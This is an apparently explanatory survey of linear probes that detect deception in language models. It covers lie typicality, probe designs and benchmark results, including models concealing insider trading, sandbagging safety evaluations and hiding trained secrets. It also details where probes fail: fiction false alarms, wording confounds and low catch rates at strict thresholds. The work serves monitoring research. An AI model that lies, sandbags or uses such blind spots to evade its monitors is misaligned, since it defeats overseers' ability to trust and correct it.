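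Nineteen pairs of stories differ only in that one story has at least one extra element. According to hellog〜英語史ブログ's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a Japanese blog post that reproduces Coleman and Kay's conclusion, in every pair most people scored the fuller story higher, and eighteen of the nineteen results were significant at the 1% level.

Coleman and Kay ranked the elements by comparing stories that differ in exactly two of them. Katerina and the boy both intend to deceive, but she says something true that she believes is false, while he says something false that he believes is true. English speakers rated her statement 5.16 and his 3.66, so believing a statement is false counted for more than its being false. Across all such comparisons, belief mattered most, then intention, then falsity.

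The averages in the table give the same order. In the English scores, believing the statement false adds 2.6 points on average, intending to deceive adds 1.5, and actual falsity adds 1.0. A sum of these effects comes within half a point of all eight scores. People's judgments of lies are therefore close to a weighted sum of features, which is also how a linear probe computes its score. This doesn't show how people reach those judgments, and a sum with four adjustable numbers is easy to fit to only eight scores.

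The study also had only one story for each combination, so it can't separate the effect of an element from the rest of the plot. For example, the party story involves good manners as well as a missing intention to deceive. A middling average also doesn't prove that anyone thought a story was half a lie. If 41% of people were very sure that Mary lied and the other 59% were very sure that she didn't, her average would also be about 3.5. Someone who labels training data for a probe would want to know whether a story is a borderline case or people disagree about the definition, because the two problems need different remedies.

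### The same stories in other languages

In the versions that Adha compares, Arabic and Hungarian speakers ranked the elements in the same order as English speakers. Spanish and Russian speakers also put belief first, but ranked falsity above intention. Japanese, Indonesian and Mandarin speakers put falsity first.

Adha concludes that Indonesian and Mandarin speakers disregard belief, but his scores show only that they give it less weight than falsity. In both languages, a statement's score rises by about 0.7 points on average when the person making it believes it is false. It rises more when the statement is actually false, by 3.1 points in Indonesian and 2.2 in Mandarin. The nurse's honest mistake scores 5.44 in Mandarin, compared with 2.97 in English.

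Translation may explain part of the difference. Adha cites Sakaba's argument that the Japanese word *uso* can be used to say that a statement is untrue without accusing the speaker of anything. If annotators label activations with a word like that, the probe might detect errors as well as deception.

Researchers have also questioned the English result. In *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn describes a 2015 study by Turri and Turri in which people read about a man who tries to mislead federal agents about where his friend is but accidentally tells them the truth. More than 80% said he had lied. When the options were that he "actually did lie" or "only thinks he lied", 90% chose "only thinks he lied". Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann suspected that people had taken the reworded question to be about whether the statement was true. When they added a reminder to both options that the statement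 had turned out to be true, a clear majority chose "actually did lie". Viebahn concludes that most English speakers accept that a lie can be true.

### Definitions with sharp edges

Philosophers have usually tried to define lying by conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. By this definition Katerina lied, because she believed she was well, but Mary didn't, because she believed what she said.

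Each condition has critics. A witness threatened by a murderer may deny seeing the murder, even though he knows the investigator has him on video. He seems to be lying, but he can't expect the investigator to believe him. Many philosophers have therefore dropped the intention to deceive from their definitions of lying. Others have replaced it or added conditions, such as that the speaker must invite the listener's trust.

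Philosophers also disagree about misleading implications. In Viebahn's example, a dying patient asks her doctor about her son, who was well the day before but has since been killed. If the doctor answers "He's fine", she lies. If she answers that she saw him yesterday and he was fine, most philosophers would say she only misleads. Ordinary speakers sometimes count such statements as lies. In one set of fifteen stories with false implications, people on average counted only two as lies, but when Wiegmann made the speaker's intention to deceive explicit, the number rose to nine. In *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer presented 400 people with fourteen such stories and concluded that the traditional definition may be too narrow to match the everyday concept.

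Under Viebahn's own definition, a speaker lies when she commits herself to something she believes is false, whether she states it, implies it or shows it in a doctored photograph. The doctor's second answer doesn't commit her to the claim that the son is still alive, so it is misleading but not a lie.

A category can have a sharp definition even if some members are more typical than others. A whale is fully a mammal, though an unusual one. For a probe, the definition determines the labels, and typicality may help predict which correctly labelled cases the probe gets wrong. Under the definition adopted at the start, deception includes true statements meant to mislead, so Mary's answer belongs in the deceptive class. It is an atypical member if most of the training examples are outright lies like Moe's.

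### What a probe can learn from outright lies

A deception probe can't detect an honest mistake like the nurse's, because a model that made it would represent its answer as true. Of Coleman and Kay's three elements, that leaves belief and intention for the probe to detect.

In a training set of outright lies and ordinary honest answers, representing a statement as false and intending to deceive always occur together, so you can't tell from the labels which one matters. Suppose that representing a statement as false moves the activation 3 units in one direction, and intending to deceive moves it 1 unit at right angles to that. Outright lies are then at (3, 1) and honest answers at (0, 0). The nearest-mean rule gives the coordinates weights of 3 and 1 and flags any answer whose weighted sum is above 5. It passes Mary's answer, at (0, 1), which scores 1, and flags the polite guest's, at (3,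 0), which scores 9. If the two distances were reversed, the probe would flag Mary's answer and pass the guest's.

The weights therefore depend on how strongly the model represents each element, which need not match the order people gave. If the researcher adds labelled examples of both atypical cases, a logistic probe can learn to use the intention coordinate alone. A nearest-mean probe's weights will change much less if the new cases are a small share of the training data.

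Fiction raises the same problem. The traditional definition excludes novels, jokes and plays because the speaker doesn't intend the audience to believe the false statements in them. Sweetser (2012), in *The definition of lie*, traces the meaning of "lie" to cultural models of how people exchange information, and a novel is not an ordinary exchange of information. But the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes an actor who delivers a line about his short life to make the audience believe he himself is dying. The traditional definition counts this as a lie, although the words are the same as in an innocent performance. Labelling all role-play as innocent would train a probe to miss cases like this.

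### Harm as a list and as a goal

Harm has even less of a natural boundary than lying, because whoever writes a safety policy partly decides what counts as harm. The Qwen team's categories, for example, include both violence and copyright violation. A recipe for a bomb and the full text of a recent novel have little in common except that a policy prohibits both. If the policy later allowed longer quotations from novels, some labels would change even though the model's activations would not.

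Policies do have a purpose, though, and the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people form for a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet or clothes to wear in the snow. He called them goal-derived categories. In 1985 he found that closeness to the average largely determined how typical a member of an ordinary category, such as birds, seemed. It played no role in goal-derived categories, where the best members were the ones closest to an ideal. The ideal diet food has no calories, even though few foods that dieters eat come close to that. Later work found that ideals also shape social, consumer and ordinary categories, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so the contrast is less sharp than it first appeared.

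If a policy is meant to prevent serious damage, its clearest case of harm might be a request for a working plan to kill thousands of people. Such requests are rare, and the average harmful request in the training data is probably much milder, such as a clumsy attempt at fraud. The Qwen team labels requests that fall between clearly harmful and harmless "controversial". Barsalou (1983) describes the same gradation in categories generally, from prototypical members through unclear cases to prototypical non-members.

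A nearest-mean probe can rank cases by an ideal even though it stores averages. Suppose severity is one direction in activation space, with harmless requests averaging 0 and harmful ones 3. The boundary is then at 1.5, and the score keeps rising beyond 3, so a request at 10 scores much higher than the average harmful request. A detector that stored only the harmful average and flagged whatever was close to it would score the request at 10 lower than the average one and might miss it. The linear score has this advantage only if extreme requests lie further along the same direction, and they may not, since a plan for a chemical attack may differ from fraud in kind as well as in severity.

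### What each design should get wrong

The predictions below assume that all four designs use the same activations and training examples, and have thresholds that give the same false positive rate on ordinary text. The nearest-mean probe uses ordinary distance, and the logistic probe has a moderate penalty on its weights. The mixture has a handful of clusters in each class, each with its own spread. The exemplar set uses the generalized context model, with similarity that falls fairly steeply with distance. "Lie" means any deceptive or harmful case.

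| Case | Nearest-mean probe | Logistic probe | Mixture | Exemplar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subtype, present in training | Misses it unless it lies in the same direction as the common kinds, because a few examples barely move the average | Catches it if a straight boundary can include it, because poorly classified examples get more weight | Catches it if it has enough examples to form a cluster; otherwise a larger cluster may absorb it | Catches cases close to the stored ones, because common lies can't average them away |
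| Subtype absent from training | Catches it only if it shares a feature with the known kinds | Also needs a shared feature, and may have learned to rely on others that the new kind lacks | Misses it unless it is near a known cluster | Misses it unless it is nearer to stored lies than to innocent text |
| Extreme case of a known kind | Catches it if it lies further along the same direction, because the score keeps rising | Catches it for the same reason | May miss it, because a wide innocent cluster can fit distant cases better than a narrow cluster of lies | Catches it if stored lies are still clearly nearest |
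| Innocent lookalike, such as fiction or role-play | False alarm, because it shares much with lies and a few labelled lookalikes barely move the innocent average | False alarm if training had no lookalikes; with some, their large errors can correct the weights | Passes it if similar cases have their own innocent cluster | Passes it if similar innocent cases are stored; otherwise the nearest examples may be lies |
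| True and false statements in identical words | Separates them if truth changes the activations along its direction, because the shared wording adds equally to both scores | Has the best chance, because training can also reduce the weight of irrelevant variation | Often confuses them, because clusters tend to follow topic and wording | Often confuses them, because both resemble the same stored examples |
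| Mislabelled training case | Little damage, because the average dilutes it | Some damage, because its large error gives it a heavy weight, which the penalty limits | Little damage inside a large cluster, but errors nearby if it forms its own | Errors on new cases close to it |

The mixture can misclassify extreme cases because each cluster has its own spread. In the severity example, suppose that harmless requests have a standard deviation of 2 and a cluster of harmful ones has a standard deviation of 0.5. A request at 10 is 5 standard deviations from the harmless centre but 14 from the harmful one, so the mixture classifies it as harmless, although it is more severe than anything in training. Giving all clusters the same spread would prevent this error. An exemplar set that compares the two classes also avoids it, unless its designer requires a case to have some minimum similarity to a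 stored lie.

Suppose a model says "The folder is still there" once when the folder exists and once after deleting it. If the model processed only that sentence, its activations would be the same both times, so every probe would give both statements the same score. In a real conversation, the earlier text about the deletion can change the activations for the later words.

That change may be small compared with everything else that varies. Suppose it is 1 unit in one direction, and activations also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction and in each of 4,000 others. A linear probe that had learned the right direction would almost never confuse the two statements. A detector that stored one true and one false copy, and picked whichever was closer by ordinary distance, would be right only about 67% of the time, because the small random differences add up across the 4,000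 directions. Storing many copies would help, and so would a distance measure that ignored most of those directions.

The logistic probe is predicted to do best or tie for best in several rows, but mainly when training includes labelled examples of the difficult case. The nearest-mean probe may do better on a subtype absent from training, because averaging keeps what the known subtypes share, while logistic regression may find a shortcut that works only on them. The table can't show which effect is larger, because that depends on the model's activations.

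### From people to probes

The experiments on category learning don't establish these predictions, because psychologists were asking which model best describes people. If people mistake whales for fish, a model that makes the same mistake fits them better than one that classifies every whale correctly. An exemplar model's success in describing how people classify rocks is therefore little evidence that an exemplar set would be an accurate detector. Findings about forgetting don't apply either, since a computer can keep every stored activation unchanged.

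The participants in those experiments also got clear feedback and usually saw the categories about equally often. A monitor has to find rare lies among many honest replies, and some of its training labels will be wrong. A design that would do well in a balanced experiment may therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful as a monitor.

People can also change what they attend to as they learn. A probe can learn new weights, but it usually can't change the activations it receives. The model's training has already determined how close concealment is to invention and fiction is to lying, so people's ratings may be a poor guide to which lies are atypical for a probe. English speakers find Mary's answer less of a lie than the guest's politeness, but in the example with two coordinates, either could be the one the probe flags. Researchers could test this by having people rate deceptive statements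 and comparing the ratings with how far each statement's activation is from the deceptive average.

An adversary may also search for whatever a particular probe misses, which the materials in a psychology experiment never do.

Only the predictions that follow from how the detectors calculate their scores, rather than from how people learn, still hold despite these differences. If two cases have identical activations, no design can separate them. A small subtype has little influence on an average, so a nearest-mean probe will miss it if it lies in a different direction from the common kinds. A wrong label distorts nearby scores more in an exemplar set where similarity falls steeply with distance than in an average of many cases.

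The predictions for new subtypes, extreme cases and lookalikes depend more on how the model represents deception. They could fail even if the reasoning is sound, because the model represents all deception along one direction or separates fiction from lying so clearly that no probe flags fiction. To find out why a nearest-mean probe misses a kind of lie, a researcher could add labelled examples of it and retrain all four designs on the same activations. If the logistic probe then catches new lies of that kind and the nearest-mean probe still doesn't, averaging was probably the problem. If none of the designs improves, the layer may not contain the distinction in a form they can use.

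## How well does a single direction detect deception, and which lies does it miss?

A single direction detects most lies that a model tells on instruction, but it can score other lies as less deceptive than honest answers. It also raises false alarms on fiction and role-play. These failures can come from the training examples, the layer or the threshold, so they don't necessarily mean that one direction is too simple.

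### One sentence, two instructions

Many deception probes are trained on instruction pairs, a method described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The researcher gives the model a simple factual sentence, such as one about the blue whale, twice, as if the model had written it. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other follows the same instruction with a deceptive person instead. The researcher records the activations for every token of the sentence except the last five, which would show whether the sentence calls the whale the largest mammal or the smallest. The remaining words therefore give no clue to the label. Logistic regression then finds weights that separate the activations under the two instructions.

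Pairing each sentence with both an honest and a deceptive instruction cancels out the topic. If the sentence contributes t to an activation, the deceptive instruction u and the honest one v, the pair's activations are t + u and t + v, and their difference is u − v. The difference between the two averages is therefore also u − v, whatever the sentences are about. Logistic regression weights the examples differently, but the topic is of little use to it either, because each topic appears equally often under both labels. However, u − v includes everything that the word "deceptive" changes, such as playing a dishonest character. The labels also record which instruction the model was given, not whether it lied, and the model never chooses to deceive anyone in the probe's training data.

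Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on such pairs and on simple role-playing scenarios, then tested them on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic settings. In one, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe trained on instruction pairs.

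Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it, rather than 1% of replies. After they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on the role-playing test, down from 96%.

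A few short replies could cause an error like this. Suppose 980 honest replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, and 20 have five tokens each and high scores. The short replies contribute only 100 of the 196,100 tokens, so if the threshold is set so that 1% of all tokens score above it, all of theirs do. The probe then flags at least 2% of the replies. Raising the threshold to prevent this also makes the probe miss more lies, although the direction hasn't changed.

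Cooney and colleagues also tested the method on trivia answers from 31 open-weight models told to lie or be honest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.84, and more capable models tended to score higher. For each model, they chose among a difference of averages, logistic regression and a small neural network, so some of these probes may use more than one direction.

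### Fiction and the limits of reading the text

The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues sometimes flagged completely honest replies. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) confirmed that such probes pick up misleading correlations. Natarajan and colleagues report that these probes often flag fiction and role-play. Both are innocent lookalikes, which a probe is expected to flag if its training data includes none (see the previous section).

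The training data could explain these errors even if a good linear boundary exists. The training sentences are plain statements of fact, so they include no statements that are invented but not deceptive. A direction that mixes deception with invention may fit such data as well as one that isolates deception. Jayabahu cites work by Kumar in which training on a wider range of text styles fixed some failures of deception probes.

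Parrack and colleagues also compared monitors that could use a probe's scores with monitors that read only the transcript. The difference measures what the probe adds. If a probe finds only lies that are visible in the text, a language model reading the conversation could replace it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, list this comparison among those in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, but they describe the overall evidence as mixed.

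Whether a probe does better than a judge that only reads the text depends on what the text reveals. On Llama-3.3-70B's trivia answers, the probe of Cooney and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.84. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the conversation without the instruction to lie and scored only 0.53. A wrong answer to a trivia question could be an honest mistake, and Llama doesn't write out any reasoning that would show whether it was. On most models that do write out their reasoning, the judge did better than the probe. On GLM-5.1, for example, the judge scored 0.98 and the probe 0.91.

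### Lies that nobody told the model to tell

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. As in the MASK benchmark, a response counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives without pressure to lie. Two of the datasets come from models that Kretschmar and colleagues trained to lie.

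The table gives the AUROC of instruction-pair probes for Llama-3.3-70B on the other five datasets. Kretschmar and colleagues used layer 20 of the model's 80. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe the same way at layer 40.

| Dataset | What the model lies about | Prompt encourages lying? | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Convincing Game | Itself, such as whether it is human | Yes | 1.00 | 0.97 |
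| Instructed Deception | Facts about the world | Yes | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider Trading | Its own conduct | Yes | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The answer to a hazardous question | No | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows a hazardous answer | No | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Mean | | | 0.68 | 0.78 |

At layer 20, the probe does well on the three datasets that encourage lying and badly on the two that don't. This fits its training, in which an instruction distinguished every deceptive example from its honest partner, so the training data included no harm-pressure lies. But at layer 40, the same method ranks responses well on the knowledge report and worse than chance on insider trading, so the kind of lie alone doesn't determine how well the probe does.

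The wording of the knowledge report may explain both of its scores. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. A rule that flags every denial would therefore catch 90% of the lies and flag 7% of the honest responses, for an AUROC of 0.916. The opposite rule, which treats denials as honest, would score 0.084. The layer 40 probe scores close to the rule that flags denials, and the layer 20 probe scores close to the opposite rule, so both may respond mainly to the wording.

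The probe at layer 40 catches none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, despite an AUROC of 0.94. It ranks the lies above most honest knowledge reports, but nearly all knowledge reports score low compared with ordinary answers.

Kretschmar and colleagues also trained a probe on the benchmark itself, and it scored 0.97 on the knowledge report. A linear boundary can therefore separate these responses. But a rule based only on the wording scores 0.916, so the probe's score is weak evidence that it detected the lies themselves.

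Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on 1,000 examples from a dataset of direct lies and truthful replies, then tested them on Mistral's knowledge reports at two layers. The difference of averages scored 0.14 and 0.19, logistic regression 0.14 and 0.13, and a more flexible probe with a curved boundary 0.16 and 0.12, so the added flexibility didn't solve the problem. A linear probe did far better with relevant examples. Logistic regression trained on half of the knowledge reports scored 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half, though it read the activations after a follow-up question, so its training examples were not the only difference.

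Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial as the opposite of a direct lie. The wording of the answers could produce the same scores, because most honest answers in this dataset claim knowledge and most lies deny it.

The low scores on Harm-Pressure Choice may also come partly from wrong test labels. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's answers, and its judgments differed from the labels for 34% of the supposed lies. If all of those answers were honest and every other label were correct, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Mislabeling on that scale would not explain a score below chance.

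### How a probe can rank the truth backwards

Jayabahu shows how a probe can score far below chance even though the truth is easy to decode. In his game, the model's instructions state a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations to predict the bit could have learned either. With rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe that learned the expected answer gets the true bit backwards.

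In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards to play this game, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the final layer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. All the probes were linear, so the difference came from the training examples. The probes trained on both kinds had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the bit, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the same ambiguity caused the failures in other studies.

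Natarajan and colleagues found a similar contrast on more varied lies. Their instruction-pair probe for Gemma-2-9B had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. Its scores ranged from 0.984 on Convincing Game to 0.374 on a dataset where models are pressured to contradict known facts. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain differences that a linear probe can use, although some may reflect topic or wording. Matching the training instructions to the kind of deception also helped, as the next section discusses.

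Probes transfer poorly partly because many directions can fit the same training data. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments. They repeatedly removed the direction a probe used and trained another on what was left, finding about 20 usable directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Any one of these may be enough to separate the original arguments, but we can't tell from the training data which will also work on a new kind of lie.

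### Models trained to keep a secret

Lies that a model learns during training could differ from lies it tells on instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. The instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these trained lies. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a misplaced threshold explains part of the drop in accuracy.

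Cooney and colleagues also put the gender secret in the instructions of a model without this training. The probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.5, so training the model to lie can't be the only cause of the probe's failure. A different probe, trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the same test. It differed from the first probe in both its training examples and where it read the activations, and either difference could explain the higher score.

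Other tests may contain no lie for a probe to detect. A model trained to deny knowing the user's gender might have learned the denial without believing anything about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues gave such a model from Liars' Bench new tasks in which gender was relevant, and it assumed the gender it was supposedly hiding only 49% of the time. Even a model that held the belief wouldn't use it every time, so this result doesn't rule out the belief, but a probe's low score on such a dataset is poor evidence against the probe.

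### Subtracting honest roles from deceptive ones

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built a direction using only averages and no labelled lies. They asked a model to play eight deceptive roles, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and an archivist. In each role, the model answered ten questions under two versions of the role's instructions. They averaged the activations over the tokens and answers to get one point per role, then subtracted the average of the honest points from the average of the deceptive points.

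This direction is the difference of averages from the nearest-mean rule, with roles instead of individual lies as the examples. The questions were all about leaving out damaging information, so the deceptive average is closer to a prototype of hiding facts than of making them up. Mahadik and Skapars tested the direction on small Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and found it generalized to five deception datasets they had not used to build it. The test sets had only 40 to 201 examples each, and none contained denials of knowledge.

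Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the direction for Llama-3.3-70B. On the knowledge report, it scored 0.148 at layer 20 and 0.593 at layer 40. They noticed that the deceptive roles controlled what they disclosed but never pretended to be ignorant, so they added four roles that know the answer and deny knowing it, three that don't know and say so, and three that know and give the answer. At layer 40, the added roles raised the direction's mean AUROC over the five datasets from 0.798 to 0.899. The instruction-pair probe's mean was 0.778.

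This favours the average, but the two detectors were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. In another test, Al Zami and colleagues scored eight datasets from a lie-detection competition. The instruction-pair probe averaged 0.784 and the wider role direction averaged 0.705. On another set of lies, which Llama told on instruction, the two scored about the same, at 0.971 and 0.977.

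### Comparison with random directions

The wider role direction scored 0.912 on the knowledge report, but a random direction can do as well there. Al Zami and colleagues scored the same responses with 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95% of the AUROCs, which they called the random band, reached up to 0.926 at layer 40. Random directions can score this high when two groups of responses differ greatly in one respect, such as claiming or denying knowledge, because many of them pick up part of that difference. About half of them rank the groups in the wrong order, so the band also extends far below 0.5.

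As a second check, Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 random roles from a published list of 274, divided them randomly into groups, and built directions from the groups in the same way. The direction built from deceptive and honest roles had a mean AUROC of 0.899 over the five datasets, while 97.5% of the random groupings scored below 0.814, so the choice of roles mattered. But adding random roles to a random direction could raise its mean by as much as 0.253, so the improvement of 0.101 from the ten new roles might be luck.

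The direction may also respond to something broader than deception. Al Zami and colleagues built another direction by subtracting critic and sceptic roles from flatterer and other sycophantic roles. None of these roles was chosen to be deceptive, yet with the knowledge report left out, this direction ranked lies slightly better than the one built from deceptive roles (0.936 against 0.917).

### The same words, true and false

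To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues selected the knowledge reports in which Llama's whole response was "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest responses. The original role direction scored 0.715 and the wider one 0.721, both within the band of scores from random directions, which reached 0.733. These results give no reason to prefer either direction to a random one, though they don't prove that the directions detect nothing.

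A high score on the full dataset can be misleading because the dataset contains few honest denials. A direction built only from the ten new roles had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on it, by far the best of the detectors that weren't trained on the benchmark. But the direction flagged 95% of the honest denials as well as 88% of the lies, so it was detecting denials rather than lies.

Al Zami and colleagues then looked for a difference between knowing and not knowing an answer. They used 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they inserted a denial as the model's reply, using the same two wordings throughout. They then subtracted the average activation after unanswerable questions from the average after answerable ones to get a knowledge direction.

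The table compares this direction with the wider role direction on denials that have the same wording. For Gemma, the denials share only their opening sentence.

| Model | Lies | Honest responses | Wider role direction | Knowledge direction | Top of random band |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | 78 | 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 494 | 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435 | 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
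| Gemma | 34 | 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction is clearly above the band on Llama and Mistral, narrowly above it on Qwen, and below the top of the band on Gemma, where there are few lies. It may still be detecting something about the questions rather than what the model knows, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions. A classifier that read only the text could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time.

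A probe trained by logistic regression, rather than built from averages, can also separate some lies from honest answers in the same words. On Llama's identical denials, the instruction-pair probe, which was trained this way on instructions to deceive, scored 0.779 at the same layer. That is not statistically distinguishable from the knowledge direction's score.

Knowing an answer isn't deceptive, so the knowledge direction can detect only part of a lie. Suppose one coordinate is 1 if the model knows the answer and another is 1 if it denies knowing. A false denial is at (1, 1), an honest denial at (0, 1) and an honest claim to know at (1, 0). A linear probe can detect the false denial by adding the coordinates and setting the threshold at 1.5. Al Zami and colleagues similarly added the scores from their two directions. The sum scored 0.787 on Llama's identical denials, but its mean over the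 five datasets was 0.906, not clearly better than the role direction's 0.899.

A bluff, in which a model claims to know an answer it doesn't know, would be harder to detect. It is at (0, 0), so the two kinds of lie are at opposite corners of a square and the two kinds of honest answer are at the other corners. Lies and honest answers then have the same average, (½, ½), and no line separates them. No single direction could distinguish both kinds of lie from honest answers unless the activations also contained a feature common to both kinds of lie.

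Hollinsworth and colleagues provide stronger evidence that activations can differ when the words don't. They took two models trained to have different hidden goals and had both deny having one of those goals, so one denial was true and the other false. A probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe was a small neural network that read several layers and many tokens, trained on about 153,000 transcripts. The activations therefore contained enough information to tell the denials apart, but the result doesn't show that a probe using a single direction could have done so.

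### Few lies caught at strict thresholds

Al Zami and colleagues also measured the share of lies that six detectors caught when the threshold flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers. The table gives the average for each model.

| Detector | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Original role direction | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
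| Wider role direction | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Original role + knowledge directions | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Wider role + knowledge directions | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Every detector missed more than half of the lies on every model. The best caught 47% on Llama, even though its mean AUROC was 0.899. It caught 77% when allowed to flag 10% of honest answers, but that false alarm rate is far too high for most monitors.

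These figures are lower than the 73.2% that Cooney and colleagues found on the role-playing test, but both the lies and the honest answers used to set the threshold were different. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary chat, while these figures use honest answers from the same dataset as the lies, which resemble the lies much more closely. For the knowledge direction on Llama, for example, a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers flagged 23% of the honest answers in the five datasets.

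Qwen's results were the worst, and Al Zami and colleagues first suspected that it had played the roles badly. Only 28% of its answers were fully in character, compared with 69% for Llama. Changing the prompts raised Qwen's share to 69%, but at the middle layer the wider role direction still ranked lies slightly worse than chance on average. The direction's average AUROC across datasets rose to 0.852 at a deeper layer, which they found only by searching.

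## Do several deception probes do better than one?

Several specialised probes can detect deception better than one general probe if the operator knows which kind of lie to expect. Much of that advantage disappears when researchers train one linear probe on labelled examples of every kind. Either approach can still miss a kind of lie that was not in the training data.

### A probe for each kind of deception

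Natarajan and colleagues took sixteen kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy by Druckman and Bjork, including white lies, bluffs, evasion, concealment and forgery. They had a language model write a pair of instructions for each kind, then trained an instruction-pair probe on each pair. For concealment, for example, one instruction tells the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the other tells it to hide how it knows things. The factual sentences stayed the same.

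In a trial of 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The method itself favours this result, because the topic of each fact cancels out of the comparison. New facts therefore change the probe's direction very little, while new instructions can produce a different direction.

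The baseline, the general instruction-pair probe from the previous section, had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. Natarajan and colleagues picked one probe using 50 validation examples from each of three test sets, and its mean AUROC over all ten was 0.721. When they picked the best specialised probe separately for each test set, the mean rose to 0.797.

The gain was negligible on Convincing Game, where the baseline was already nearly perfect. It was largest on the set where models are pressured to contradict known facts, with the probe for dishonesty under pressure scoring 0.697 and the baseline 0.374. In one example from this set, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and answers truthfully about software problems with the 737 MAX. The baseline probe flags the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role calls for a lie, while the probe for overt lies correctly does not.

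### How picking the winner inflates its score

Luck can explain part of the rise to 0.797. One test set, AI Liar, has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, so the measured AUROC of a probe whose true value is 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.07. If sixteen probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 0.83. Errors tend to be correlated when probes score the same replies, which reduces the effect, but even with a correlation of 0.85 the highest score would average about 0.75.

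Natarajan and colleagues also needed the labels of each test set to find the best probe for it. An operator has no labels for live traffic and may not know what kind of lie to expect, so they couldn't choose a probe this way.

They ran two checks. For the first, they generated a new test set for each of the sixteen kinds of deception by telling a model to practise or avoid that kind, in different words from the training instructions. The matched probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The probes are therefore somewhat specialised, but many unmatched probes also did well on the sets for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, where the matched probes scored about 0.99 or higher.

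For the second check, they split each original test set in half, picked the best specialised probe on one half and ranked all sixteen probes on the other. The best probe from the first half came first again in 45% of cases (6.25% would be expected by chance) and in the top three in 67%. The results varied between test sets. On Instructed Deception the same probe won every time, but on a set where models double down on a lie, the rankings on the two halves correlated at only 0.20.

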